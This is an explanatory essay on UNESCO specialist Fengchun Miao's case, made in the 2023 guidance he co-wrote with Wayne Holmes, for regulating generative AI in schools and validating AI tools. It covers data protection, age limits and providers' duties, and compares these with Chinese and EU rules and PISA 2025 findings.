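# Fengchun Miao's calls for government regulation and validation of AI in education

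## Who Fengchun Miao is and what UNESCO's guidance can do

Fengchun Miao is a Chinese specialist in educational technology who for more than a decade led work on technology and artificial intelligence (AI) in education at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He and Wayne Holmes, a researcher at University College London, wrote UNESCO's first guidance on generative AI, *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023). They ask governments to regulate the technology in schools and protect pupils' data, and they ask schools to check AI tools before adopting them. Miao has since repeated these main points in talks.

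Generative AI, which the guidance shortens to GenAI, produces text, images, code or other content in answer to a prompt. The most familiar example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and that uses those patterns to compose an answer piece by piece. Further training makes the answers more useful. A fluent answer can still be wrong, though, and a pupil who does not yet know the subject has little means of spotting the error.

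UNESCO's response to such tools starts from what it calls a human-centred approach, in which AI should serve human capabilities and rights, and people should stay accountable for decisions. In a school, for example, a teacher has to answer for a mark that a program suggests. The guidance also draws a prohibition from this principle. According to Arab News' *UNESCO seeks regulation in first guidance on GenAI use in education* (2023), it calls for preventing the use of generative AI where it would deprive learners of the chance to develop by observing the real world, experimenting, talking with other people and reasoning on their own.

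### Career and present post

Before he joined UNESCO, Miao was Director-General of the National Research Centre for Computer Education in China's Ministry of Education, according to the Council of Europe's short biography, *Fengchun Miao*. He was responsible there for policy on information and communication technology (ICT) in schools and the national ICT curriculum standards, and he managed the national association for the use of ICT in schools. An official in that position can write a standard and expect schools to follow it, but UNESCO has no such power.

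The University of Hong Kong's *AI Competencies for Schools and Higher Education Institutions* (2026), which announced a keynote Miao gave on 15 May 2026, also includes a biography that credits him with leading the introduction of AI into the Chinese school curriculum and so contributing to the skills behind China's recent boom in AI models. Speakers' biographies tend to make large claims, and this one gives no evidence that he contributed to those skills.

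According to the same biography, he has been in charge of technology and AI in education at UNESCO since 2011. He is also a professor at Beijing Normal University, though *Fengchun Miao*, a profile by WISE, an education summit in Qatar, lists him as on leave. Much of his work has been bringing officials together. He organised Mobile Learning Week, UNESCO's yearly meeting on digital education, for nine years, and then its successor, Digital Learning Week, from 2023. He also led four international forums on AI and education between 2019 and 2022.

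His present title is less certain. The heading of the Hong Kong programme calls him chief of the Unit for Technology and AI in Education in Paris, but the biography underneath makes him "Chief Education" of the UNESCO International Institute for STEM Education. An earlier version of the University of Hong Kong's announcement had "Coordinator" instead. The abstract between the heading and the biography describes a talk by someone else, Inge Molenaar, so the organisers evidently did not check the programme closely. In January 2026, however, UN News' podcast interview *‘We need to dismantle the myths’ surrounding AI in education* (2026) introduced Shafika Isaacs as chief of the Section for Technology and AI in Education, and OEB's conference profile *Shafika Isaacs* gives her the same post at the Paris headquarters.

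The institute, in Shanghai, promotes the teaching of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. UNESCO inaugurated it in September 2025, according to Zou and Wang's *UNESCO institute inaugurated in Shanghai* (2025). It formally began operations in mid-May 2026, the week of Miao's keynote, according to Wang's *Institute to boost STEM education* (2026). Most likely, Isaacs now heads the Paris section and Miao has moved to the institute, perhaps after serving as "Lead, AI and Futures of Education", his post in 2025 according to the University of Jordan's *Keynote Speakers*. This inference relies on speakers' biographies, which organisers copy and forget to update. For example, MENA HELF's *Dr. Fengchun Miao*, for a Dubai conference in late September 2026, still listed him as chief of the unit in Paris. He held that post when the guidance came out in 2023.

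### The texts before the guidance

The guidance followed four years of drafting on AI and education. In May 2019 UNESCO and the Chinese government held a conference in Beijing, where participants adopted the Beijing Consensus on AI and Education. The participants included 50 ministers and vice-ministers and some 500 delegates from more than 100 member states, UN bodies, universities, civil society and companies, according to the preamble in the *Consenso de Beijing sobre la inteligencia artificial y la educación* (2023), a Spanish reprint. They agreed that people should control AI and that AI should enhance human capacities, and they recommended that governments plan for AI across their education systems. WISE counts the development and adoption of the Consensus among Miao's main achievements.

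Two years later, Miao, Holmes and colleagues (2021) turned those commitments into a handbook for policy-makers, *AI and education*. They explained what AI is, reviewed its uses in teaching and school management, and ended with recommendations that a ministry could adapt. They mostly had in mind older kinds of AI, such as programs that choose a pupil's next exercise or mark an essay.

In November 2021 UNESCO's General Conference, where every member state has a vote, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It covers far more than schools but includes a chapter on education and research. It also recommends that states assess the ethical impact of AI systems, which is similar to the checks on classroom tools that Miao and Holmes later proposed. It carries the most weight of UNESCO's texts in this area. It does not bind states as a treaty does, but UNESCO's constitution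 obliges each member to submit it to the competent national authorities and report on the action taken. Miao is less closely connected to this text than to the others. WISE lists him as the education contact on UNESCO's internal taskforce for AI, but governments negotiated the text.

This work hardly dealt with chatbots. In a talk for East China Normal University, Miao (2022), in *ICI International Conference║Report Shared by UNESCO Feng Chunmiao*, was still introducing the 2021 handbook as a recent report. The university posted the talk on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, UNESCO held an online meeting at which more than 40 education ministers compared their responses to generative AI. The meeting put generative AI specifically on the ministers' agenda but produced no rules. UNESCO was by then preparing guidance on it.

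### What the guidance is, and its legal force

UNESCO released the guidance on 7 September 2023, during the first Digital Learning Week. Miao and Holmes explain the techniques behind generative AI, list publicly available models and discuss "EdGPT", a name for models trained on specific data to serve education. Their regulatory proposals divide responsibility among four groups. Governmental regulatory agencies make and enforce the rules. Providers are the companies or people that develop generative AI tools or offer services that use them. Institutional users are the education authorities, schools and universities that decide which tools to adopt, and individual users are the people who use the tools, such as teachers, pupils and researchers.

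Miao and Holmes ask governments to legislate on data and set a minimum age for children to converse independently with generative AI tools. Providers should take responsibility for designing their products lawfully and ethically. Institutions should validate each tool by checking it against ethical and teaching criteria before a school adopts it and again while it is in use.

The guidance is non-binding advice to states, so none of the four has to do any of this. It has much lower standing than the 2021 Recommendation because no assembly of states voted on it and no government has to report to UNESCO on it. According to a notice in the publication, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily UNESCO's.

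That notice fits awkwardly with how the guidance was presented to the public. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* described it as a call by the agency itself and as the first attempt to create a global standard. That description is partly fair, because UNESCO published the text and launched it at its own event, and its Director-General recommended it. But the member states never agreed to it, so their governments have made no commitment to follow it.

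A document of this kind can supply wording and arguments to officials who already want to act. UNESCO can also provide training. In *Human-centred AI competency development*, the slides for his Hong Kong keynote, Miao (2026) counts more than 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries who attended seminars, and over 50 countries that are developing or completing national AI competency frameworks. However, those frameworks set out what teachers and pupils should know about AI, not rules for companies.

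There is less evidence that the guidance influenced regulation. China issued its interim measures on generative AI services in July 2023, two months before the guidance appeared, and the European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, so neither can have originated with Miao and Holmes. Arab News noted that other countries were far behind in drafting AI laws at the time, and those countries would have had the most room to borrow the guidance's wording.

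More recently, at Digital Learning Week in September 2026, education ministers or their delegates from 23 countries adopted a statement on protecting education as a common good. Mu Cancan's short report for the newspaper *China Education Daily*, *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》* (穆, 2026), lists the statement's eight priorities. One is to set conditions for using AI in education, including that outsiders can audit the systems and users can move their data elsewhere. In another, the signatories promise to build their own capacity to evaluate AI systems, monitor them and stop using them when necessary. This is close to the 2023 guidance's recommendations for public authorities. However, it is only a promise to build capacity, and it comes from 23 countries, while UNESCO has more than 190 members. The similarity alone also doesn't show how much the ministers took from Miao and Holmes.

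### Telling Miao's words from UNESCO's

The guidance has two authors, UNESCO's name on the cover and a disclaimer inside, so quotations about it are easy to misattribute. Reuters' launch story quoted Stefania Giannini, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Education. In the version published by Arab News, she described governments and schools as embracing "a radically unfamiliar technology that even leading technologists do not claim to understand". That story does not quote Miao, and neither does the UN News launch report, which quotes Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General. She warned that generative AI can "cause harm and prejudice" and called for government safeguards.

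Two months earlier, Giannini had also published an essay under her own name, *Generative AI and the future of education* (2023). In it she writes as a linguist by training and suggests that the AI revolution may make earlier digital ones look minor. She and Azoulay have since left the posts they held in 2023, according to Beijing Normal University's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*. Their worries overlap with Miao's, but that does not justify attributing their statements to him.

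Press interviews with Miao are scarce in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, and he makes his case mainly in publications and talks. The talks do not always separate his own views from UNESCO's. East China Normal University labelled his 2022 talk as the speaker's personal opinion (and gave his name incorrectly as "Feng Chunmiao"), but near the start Miao used the words "According to UNESCO" to introduce the view that AI will not change education unless people ensure that it serves the public good.

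The May 2026 slides are better evidence that Miao holds the argument himself. His is the only name on the title slide, which gives UNESCO as his affiliation. His first strategy for the teachers' framework is "Regulate AI and ensure trustworthy AI tools for education", and under it he lists criteria for validation and the same four groups that the guidance makes responsible. Elsewhere in the slides, he calls administrative or commercial hype about AI "anti-educational" where people lack competency in AI.

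A proposal from the guidance can therefore be attributed to Miao and Holmes together, and to Miao alone where he repeats it under his own name. The slides give a conclusion in half a line and leave out most of the reasons, which readers usually have to find in the guidance he wrote with Holmes.

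## The argument that schools adopt AI faster than policy can follow

Miao and Holmes argue in section 2.2 of the 2023 guidance that companies release new generative models faster than governments can write laws about them. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, and few parliaments can pass a law in that time. The dominant providers also resist independent academic review of their systems. Public bodies therefore lack the time and information to judge the tools, and schools adopt them with no rules to protect their pupils. Miao and Holmes conclude that generative AI "first needs to be regulated" before education can benefit from it.

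A provider's secrecy only partly prevents outsiders from evaluating its chatbot. Anyone with an account can test the chatbot's answers, and researchers can measure whether pupils learn with it, without the provider's help. Outsiders do need that help to find out what data the model was trained on or what happens to pupils' conversations. The provider has also often replaced the model by the time a classroom study appears, so a ministry may know very little about the chatbot pupils are using now, even if it knows a fair amount about last year's.

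Two figures from 2023 supported the claim that policy lagged behind adoption. By July, only China had issued specific rules on generative AI. Fewer than 10% of the more than 450 schools and universities UNESCO surveyed had a policy or formal guidance on it. These institutions belonged to UNESCO's own networks, according to DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI* (2023), so they were not a random sample. Business Insider Bangladesh attributed the low figure largely to the absence of national regulations. That may be part of the reason, but head teachers can set rules on homework without national legislation, and UNESCO ran the survey within six months of ChatGPT's release.

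### Whether the gap has closed

The best recent figures on pupils come from PISA 2025, the latest round of tests of 15-year-olds by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part (Cormann, *International launch of PISA 2025*, 2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s PISA toppers use less AI. Singapore students uses more* (2026) reported that 46% of pupils across the OECD said they used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* found that about one in five used AI for schoolwork almost daily. The pupils answered in 2025, so these figures probably understate use today.

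The data on policy are less complete. Governments have mostly responded with guidance. Ten of 23 countries in a 2025 European study had formally included generative AI in their education strategies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. Such strategies do not bind providers as a law would.

Media & Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal* cites a 2025 UNESCO figure that 19% of universities have a formal AI policy. The higher figure in EdCentral's *Two-thirds of higher education institutions have or are developing guidance on AI* probably comes from the same survey but includes universities that were still drafting guidance. If so, the 19% applies to universities with ties to UNESCO, not to universities worldwide as Media & Learning reports. In Britain, 95% of undergraduates use generative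 AI, while two-fifths of universities have no public policy on it, according to Times Higher Education's *University AI policies ‘promise support but deliver surveillance’* (2026).

Schools are harder to judge because there seems to be no worldwide count of their AI policies since 2023. The nearest substitute is a PISA question, to which 63% of pupils across the OECD answered that they learn at school how to assess the quality of AI-generated information. Many teachers have evidently started teaching this, whether or not their school has a written policy.

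The gap in written guidance has narrowed since 2023, though use has also grown. The gap in oversight is still wide. In its *Digital Education Outlook*, the OECD (2026) describes generative AI as "largely used beyond institutional control", because much of it is free and easy to use. A school policy has little effect on a pupil with a private account. At Digital Learning Week in 2026, ministers promised to build their capacity to evaluate AI, which suggests that they did not yet have enough.

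### Miao's case in 2026

In his Hong Kong keynote, Miao put less weight on the speed of lawmaking than on whether AI is ready for schools. He wrote on one slide that AI is "far from a sufficient maturity" and listed what is missing: safe foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products), tools made specially for education, skilled users, people to support them, and "social contracts". By "social contracts" he seems to mean an agreed settlement between people and AI. He gave more detail on a later slide: people stay accountable for how they use AI and control its impact, and developers make tools that are inclusive and explainable.

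On the same slide, Miao calls hype "anti-educational" and describes AI for education as a "spillover effect" of AI competencies. In other words, good classroom use follows once people understand the technology, and a ministry that buys tools before training teachers has the order wrong. The word "administrative" implies that officials are as capable of hype as salesmen.

Miao also lists barriers that keep teachers from using AI: more pressing priorities, a lack of knowledge and support, and school equipment that is too old or does not work. He advises governments to weigh AI against those other priorities before promoting it to teachers. This test is more demanding than regulation, because a tool could be lawful, safe and accurate, and a school with broken computers and overworked staff might still do better to spend the money on something else.

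The slides contain no evidence for the claim about maturity, and the shortage of specialised tools is the part of the argument most likely to become outdated. In August 2026 the Chinese company iFLYTEK was promoting an assistant for teachers that it said saved each of them four to seven hours a week, according to Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026). This figure comes from the seller and concerns teachers' workload, not what pupils learn. But specialised tools plainly exist, and schools mainly lack a way to tell which ones are good.

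### Training as a precondition

Miao calls training and support "a precondition for effective AI in education", and UNESCO's two competency frameworks of 2024 describe what the training should achieve. The one for teachers covers five areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, the basics of AI and its applications, teaching with AI, and using AI for their own professional development. Each area has three levels, "acquire", "deepen" and "create", and only the first is for every teacher. At that level, teachers learn, for example, how a particular tool works, how to try it out, and how overreliance on AI can weaken thinking. At the "deepen" level, they assess for themselves whether a tool's design is ethical.

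The students' framework has twelve blocks. It shares the first two areas and adds AI techniques and the design of AI systems, again at three levels ("understand", "apply" and "create"). All pupils should master the middle level before they leave school, while the highest is optional. Besides programming, pupils learn to recognise problems for which nobody should use AI.

In November 2022, when UNESCO was already working on both frameworks, Miao told an audience at East China Normal University that most policy-makers "lack sufficient understanding of AI". His concern about officials therefore predates ChatGPT, and slower releases of new models would not have resolved it.

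PISA results partly support his view that schools are unprepared. Head teachers reported less readiness for digital learning in 2025 than in 2022, on average across the OECD. Teachers' skill in using digital devices in lessons fell in more countries than any other measure the OECD asked about. The OECD suggests that generative AI may have contributed by giving teachers something new to learn.

Training cannot be a strict precondition for adopting AI, because teachers acquire some of the skills in the framework by using AI tools. A sensible reading is that teachers should try the tools before pupils do, and that a few schools should adopt them before the rest. Miao also calls teachers' competence only a necessary condition for effective use, and says that teachers should not have to answer for conditions outside their duties. Governments therefore still need to regulate AI in schools even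 if teachers are trained.

### Better models and the cost of waiting

In the 2023 guidance, Miao and Holmes wrote that generative AI models do not understand the real world and cannot produce genuinely new content about it. Progress since then has made much of this assessment outdated, but most of the argument about pace still holds. Lawmakers fall further behind when models improve faster, and a more capable model doesn't make it any clearer what the provider does with a child's data.

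The tools' capability does matter to whether regulation should come first. Pupils lose little by waiting for governments to write the rules if the tools are poor, but they lose more if the tools are good, probably most where there are too few teachers. Head teachers' concern about shortages has eased since 2022, but in most countries it is still greater than in 2018, according to the OECD. A pupil with no physics teacher may not learn physics at all without a chatbot. Poorer countries also have reason to fear being left out. Tonga's education minister, Mo'ale 'Otunuku, told a conference in Beijing in August 2026 that AI must not become a resource for the privileged few, Xinhua reported.

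Pupils already use AI at home. A school that waits for regulation leaves them to use it without help, which probably hurts poorer pupils most. In PISA, pupils who often used AI for learning and were also taught to assess its output did slightly better in science than those who used it rarely or never. Pupils from better-off families reported being taught this more often.

Miao's supporters can reasonably reply that home use is a reason to regulate providers, because schools cannot control what companies offer children in the evening. Schools can also teach pupils about AI without waiting for a law, and the students' framework is meant to support such teaching.

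His side can also answer that pupils who don't use AI seem to lose little. In most countries, pupils who did not use chatbots for specific schoolwork tasks outscored those who did. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that pupils who used AI once or twice a week performed much like non-users. In one study cited by the OECD, pupils who had used AI went on to do up to 17% worse than peers who had never had it, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But the OECD also found that tools designed for learning, which give hints and guiding questions, can support more durable learning. It advises treating AI as a "scaffold, not a crutch", according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

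I would not put too much weight on the PISA comparisons.

These comparisons are correlations, and struggling pupils may turn to chatbots more often. If weekly users do as well as non-users, that is also evidence against great harm from moderate use. The comparisons reveal little about pupils who have no teacher, for whom trials of AI tutors are more relevant. The reply is enough to show that schools need not hurry, but not that every school should wait for regulation. Where the alternative is no teaching at all, supervised use of a tool that someone has checked looks better than waiting.

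### China as the hard case

China did roughly what the guidance recommends, in the recommended order. It issued rules on generative AI in 2023, guidance on AI literacy in schools from 2024, and rules on pupils' use of generative AI in 2025. Miao's slides list several Chinese laws on data and AI under the heading of regulating AI ethics and validating tools, and he presents the curriculum guidelines of Beijing and Guangdong as examples.

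In April 2026, five government bodies issued the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan*. They want "deep integration" of AI and education basically in place by 2030. They plan to introduce AI learning companions for pupils, use AI to help with lesson preparation and marking, and spread the technology in rural schools and in the central and western regions. Xinhua described the plan as a move from pilot projects to "system-wide deployment". The government is setting the pace here, which fits poorly with the argument that companies rush ahead while the state struggles to keep up.

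The plan includes much of what Miao asks for. The ministries promise standards for teachers' AI literacy, training for all teachers, and security reviews of the models used in education. But they are deploying these tools before establishing some of the standards by which they will assess them, which weakens the reading that China regulated first and is now benefiting.

Another difficulty is that the state has a lot of room to decide what pupils may read, because the security review is meant to ensure that the models' output is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good". The same plan includes models for ideological and political education, digital records on students, and AI analysis of classroom behaviour. A government can regulate AI before deploying it and still fall well short of the human-centred approach, so the argument about pace does not establish what the rules should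 contain.

Miao does not treat China's laws as sufficient. He follows his list of them with a note about the "need to build validation mechanisms to ensure safe and proper AI for education". He does not mention the April plan, though the ministry had published it five weeks before he spoke, so it is unclear whether he meant his phrase about administrative hype to apply to it.

It is too early to tell how the plan is working. In PISA 2025, 41% of pupils in Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, which was below the OECD average and far below Singapore's 66%. But those pupils answered before the plan existed and live in some of the richest parts of China. The rural schools that the ministries most want to reach have fewer resources to check what they receive.

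## The rules he wants on data, age and providers

Miao and Holmes give governments a list of steps for regulating generative AI in education. They announce six steps and then list seven, presumably because they added one late in drafting. In the order that The Silo's *Seven Steps For Countries To Regulate Generative AI In Education* repeats, governments should:

1. join an international or regional data protection regime, or pass a national law
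2. adopt or revise a national AI strategy, and fund it
3. turn ethical principles for AI into specific regulations and apply them
4. adjust or enforce copyright law to deal with AI-generated content
5. draw up rules for generative AI in particular
6. train people to use it properly in education and research
7. reflect on its long-term effects on both.

Data protection is the first step because companies trained their models on the online data of people in many countries, often without consent. The last step, a debate, is much less demanding than the others because a ministry could complete it by holding a conference. The debate was still worth having, since nobody knew in 2023 how years of doing homework with chatbots would affect children's writing.

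### Who has to do what

Regulators have the widest duties. They coordinate ministries, classify AI systems by risk, protect personal data, set the age threshold and enforce these rules. Institutions check tools before adopting them. Individual users should know a tool's terms of use, use it ethically and report illegal applications, though this is too much to ask of a ten-year-old.

Providers get the longest list, and for good reason. A school cannot inspect the data behind a chatbot, so a duty to vouch for that data would mean little if it fell on the school. Five of the providers' duties matter most in a classroom:

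- **Lawful data.** Providers should prove that their data and underlying models come from lawful sources. A small company that builds a homework app on another company's model may be unable to do this, because it depends on what the larger company discloses.
- **Explicit consent.** Where a model needs personal information, providers should collect it only with the informed and explicit consent of the people concerned.
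- **Disclosure.** Providers should tell public agencies where their data came from, how much there is and of what kind, and how the model produces its answers. Schools benefit only if the agencies pass this on.
- **Labelling.** Providers should mark AI-generated texts, images and videos as the work of a machine.
- **Complaints.** Providers should run a channel for complaints from users and the public, and deal with them promptly. A parent whose complaint the provider rejects still needs a regulator to turn to.

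One learning goal in Miao's 2026 slides on the students' framework is the idea that human accountability is "a legal obligation of AI creators and AI service providers". In many countries, no AI law yet imposes this obligation, so teachers there would have to present it as an aim.

### What pupils hand over

A pupil who opens a chatbot account gives the provider a name or email address, details of the device, and everything they type or upload. Homework can reveal private matters, such as when one pupil drafts an essay about her parents' divorce or another asks for easier wording because he is dyslexic. After a year, the provider may hold a fuller record of a child's difficulties than the school does.

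Miao and Holmes point out that using generative AI almost always means sharing data with the provider. They want laws that protect users' personal information, and authorities that find and stop unlawful storage, profiling and sharing. Profiling means using someone's data to infer things about them, such as ability or mood. But the word "unlawful" forbids nothing until a national law defines it, so legislators would still have to decide whether a provider may, for example, train its next model on pupils' essays or use them to choose advertisements.

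Consent is a poor substitute for such decisions. Children seldom understand what a company could do with their data in ten years. They can't freely refuse a tool their teacher has set for homework, and in practice their parents can't either. A flat ban on certain uses would protect a pupil whose parents click "agree" without reading.

Requiring explicit consent is also stricter than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law Miao and Holmes hold up as a model. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", which European data protection authorities accept can sometimes cover the training of AI models. A country that copies the GDPR will therefore not get the consent rule in the guidance. Lawmakers have a reason for some exceptions to consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment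 to the EU's AI Act, widened the right to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers would find it harder to make a tool fair to minority pupils if they could use only the data of those who had agreed.

Data is also hard to remove from a trained model. During training, a program makes small adjustments to billions of numbers in the model after each batch of text. The effect of one pupil's essay is spread across those numbers and mixed with the effects of all the other text, so no engineer can find the essay and delete it. The provider can train the model again without the essay, at great expense, or try one of the cheaper "unlearning" methods, which suppress particular information but can rarely be shown to have removed it. Miao and Holmes were right to worry in 2023 about the GDPR's right to erasure, although removal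 is impractical rather than impossible, as they described it.

Stored conversations are different, because a provider can delete them like any other file. The practical lesson is to keep pupils' conversations out of training from the start. In September 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on the use of personal data to train AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker*.

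In 2023 Miao and Holmes reported that 137 of 194 countries had data protection laws, a figure the UN's trade and development body had published in 2021. The World Bank's *Data protection in development* gives a 2025 count of 167 by David Banisar of the London School of Economics. The two counts may use different criteria, so the increase of 30 is approximate, but most countries have now taken the first step of passing a law.

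Enforcement is the harder part. Miao and Holmes wrote that it was unclear how far countries applied their laws, and the World Bank finds that many regulators in poorer countries lack the money and staff to investigate breaches or impose penalties. Richer jurisdictions are tightening the rules for children in particular. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, found that five of the 14 jurisdictions it compared had introduced or proposed stronger safeguards for children's data since August 2025.

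### Who owns a country's data

Separately from privacy, Miao and Holmes ask governments to protect "national data ownership". They worry that foreign technology companies will collect citizens' data, take it abroad and keep all the profit. They want rules under which both sides benefit. Miao has since put the worry more strongly, using the phrases "AI-driven colonization" and "Reclaiming intellectual sovereignty" in his 2026 slides.

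Privacy and national ownership of data can conflict. A privacy law protects pupils from anyone who misuses their records, including the education ministry. National ownership gives the state a claim on those records, and a government that wants to monitor pupils would welcome that claim.

The proposal also conflicts with the open exchange of data. The OECD counts 44 countries that introduced or deeply changed their rules on cross-border data between 2014 and 2025. Some now require companies to store data within the country, which the World Bank warns can raise costs and slow innovation. This would affect a small country most, because it has too few pupils to persuade a provider to build local servers and probably can't afford to train a large model of its own.

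Miao's other concerns make the conflict worse. According to the newsletter chinapolicy, he warned that foreign web content and unchecked machine-generated data can tilt a model's answers towards American and European norms. He also wants training data to represent the languages and cultures of the people who use a tool. But if a country keeps its texts at home, foreign models will learn even less about it. Governments could avoid much of this by sharing textbooks, literature and recordings of minority languages with developers everywhere, while keeping pupils' records, which hardly ever need to leave, in the country.

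### The age threshold

Miao and Holmes strongly recommend age restrictions for general-purpose AI tools, because these tools can expose children to unsuitable content or manipulation and most were designed for adults. They ask each country to hold a public debate on the age at which children may converse with such tools independently, and say the minimum should be 13. They also report that many commentators think 13 is too young and want laws to raise the minimum to 16. A country that chose 16 would still be following the guidance.

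Press accounts contradict each other on whether the guidance sets an age limit. UNESCO's own press release, which survives in GCED Clearinghouse's *UNESCO* (2023), said that the guidance "sets an age limit of 13" for AI tools in the classroom. UN News softened this to "considering an age limit of 13". StateScoop's *UNESCO urges governments to regulate generative AI in schools* reported limits for users under 13, while The News International, drawing on AFP, reported that the guidance suggested no minimum age.

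The last of these is wrong. The press release is also misleading, because the threshold applies to independent conversations, not classroom use. It doesn't cover an 11-year-old who works through a chatbot's answers with her teacher. Beijing Normal University's page on the guidance is the most accurate, with "age thresholds for independent use", though it omits the age.

Miao and Holmes are less reliable on the laws behind these ages. They describe the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 as barring companies from serving children under 13 without a parent's permission. The Act actually restricts the collection of personal information from these children by services that are aimed at them or whose operators know they are users. For a chatbot the result is much the same, since it collects whatever the child types. But the age limit of 13 began as a rule about data, not a finding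 about when a child can deal with a fluent and persuasive machine.

They also write that under the GDPR users must be 16 to use social media without parental permission. The rule covers online services in general where the provider relies on consent. Member states may lower the age to 13, so European law supports a limit of 13 about as well as one of 16. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Sweden 13.

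Neither number is based on research into children and chatbots, which hardly existed in 2023. A threshold of 16 would also be difficult to enforce, because nearly half of the 15-year-olds in the PISA survey already used chatbots weekly to help them learn.

Privacy advocates object that age checks collect more data. A provider can't identify the 12-year-olds without checking everyone else, usually with an identity document or a face scan, so a rule meant to protect children's data would lead providers to collect more highly sensitive data. Miao and Holmes ask countries to decide whether it is enough for users to state their own age, and to make providers responsible for verification, but they do not resolve this objection.

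One fair reply is that a separate service can check a document once and confirm only that the user is over 13, so the chatbot's provider never sees the document. Another is that a school already knows its pupils' ages and can issue accounts without a new check. School accounts largely solve the problem in schools, but it remains at home because many 13-year-olds have no identity document and a child can borrow an adult's account.

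### The law in late 2026

China and the EU have both passed rules that cover many of the same issues as the guidance. Both had started work on their rules before the guidance came out, so any similarities are not evidence that it influenced them. The table compares their rules with the five provider duties.

| Duty in the guidance | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful data | Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources | Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting copyright |
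| Explicit consent | Consent, or another ground in law | Consent is one of six grounds |
| Disclosure to agencies | Sources, scale and types of data, on request | Technical documents on request, and a public summary of training content |
| Labelling | Visible labels and hidden markers | Machine-readable markers |
| Complaints | Providers must run a complaints channel | People can complain to a public authority |

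The Chinese column comes mostly from the interim measures on generative AI services of July 2023. Their disclosure rules cover, in order, the sources, scale and types of training data, the rules for labelling it, and the workings of the algorithm. Miao and Holmes ask for the same items in the same order and cite the measures in the guidance, so they probably took the list from there.

#### The EU's AI Act

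The EU classifies AI systems by purpose. The European Union's *AI Act Documents* lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what people have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Lawmakers consider these uses high-risk because such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, according to the European Commission's *Recital 56*. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document their data and allow for human oversight.

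This fits the guidance's request that regulators classify AI by risk, but it doesn't cover all the AI used in schools. An adaptive tutor that grades a pupil's answers to choose the next lesson falls under the second use, while a general chatbot that explains photosynthesis usually falls under none of them. Miao and Holmes most wanted an age threshold for that kind of chatbot, and the Act sets no general minimum age for it.

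The high-risk rules are also late. They were due in August 2026, but the July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in education, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason is that the technical standards, which set out how providers can comply, were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Until at least December 2027, a European school can buy an AI marking system whose provider does not have to meet these requirements.

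The amendment also weakened the training requirement. Providers and organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU cited the burden on smaller firms as one reason. Miao would presumably regret the change, since he calls training a precondition.

Labelling rules have made more progress. Since 2 December 2026, providers of generative tools that were on the market before August have also had to mark their output so that software can detect it.

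#### China's labels and school guide

China's labelling measures, which Miao includes in his 2026 list of the country's AI rules, took effect in September 2025. Providers must add both a noticeable label, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, and a hidden one in the file's data. These requirements go further than the guidance, where Miao and Holmes ask only for clear labelling. The labels help most with images and video. A pupil can remove both by retyping a chatbot's essay, so a teacher can't rely on them to catch copied homework.

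The closest match to the age threshold is in the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025). A ministry committee advises schools to prohibit primary pupils from using open-ended generation on their own, though teachers may use it as a classroom aid. Middle-school pupils may analyse the logic of what a tool produces, and high-school pupils may also explore how the technology works. Chinese children usually leave primary school at about 12, so this rule is close to a threshold of 13 for independent use. Because it relies on school stage, providers don't need to collect data to check ages. But the guide is for schools, so it does little about a child using a chatbot on a parent's phone.

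The committee is stricter on data than Miao and Holmes. It says teachers must not enter personal information into AI tools, and pupils and parents should avoid doing so. It also says local authorities should keep a "whitelist" of tools that schools may use. Yet the same guide recommends two uses of AI that require pupils' personal information. Pupils would confide in an AI assistant about anxiety, under the supervision of teachers and parents, and AI study partners would diagnose each pupil's knowledge and ways of thinking.

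## How AI tools would be validated before schools use them

In section 4.3 of the 2023 guidance, Miao and Holmes ask institutions to put AI tools through strict ethical validation before officially adopting them, and to keep checking them while pupils use them.

Institutions should test for bias, especially gender bias, and check whether the training data represent people of different backgrounds, incomes, abilities and places. They should work out what informed consent means for children who can't really give it. They should also audit the tool's output for faked images, false news and hate speech. Before adopting a tool, they need to establish that it does no predictable harm and teaches effectively at the pupils' age and ability. The harm requirement is achievable because it covers only predictable harm. A tester can list the foreseeable harms, such as advice on extreme dieting, and look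 for each one, though nobody can prove that a chatbot will never harm a child.

Miao and Holmes say institutions and teachers should act quickly to reduce or remove problems, but they set no pass mark for AI tools and no rule for when to withdraw one.

How much checking a tool needs depends on its risk. Regulators should sort generative AI systems into levels, from unacceptable ones that violate human rights down to low-risk ones, and reserve the strictest rules for the riskiest. A program that turns a teacher's notes into a quiz could pass after a short review, while one that talks to children on its own should get the full set of checks.

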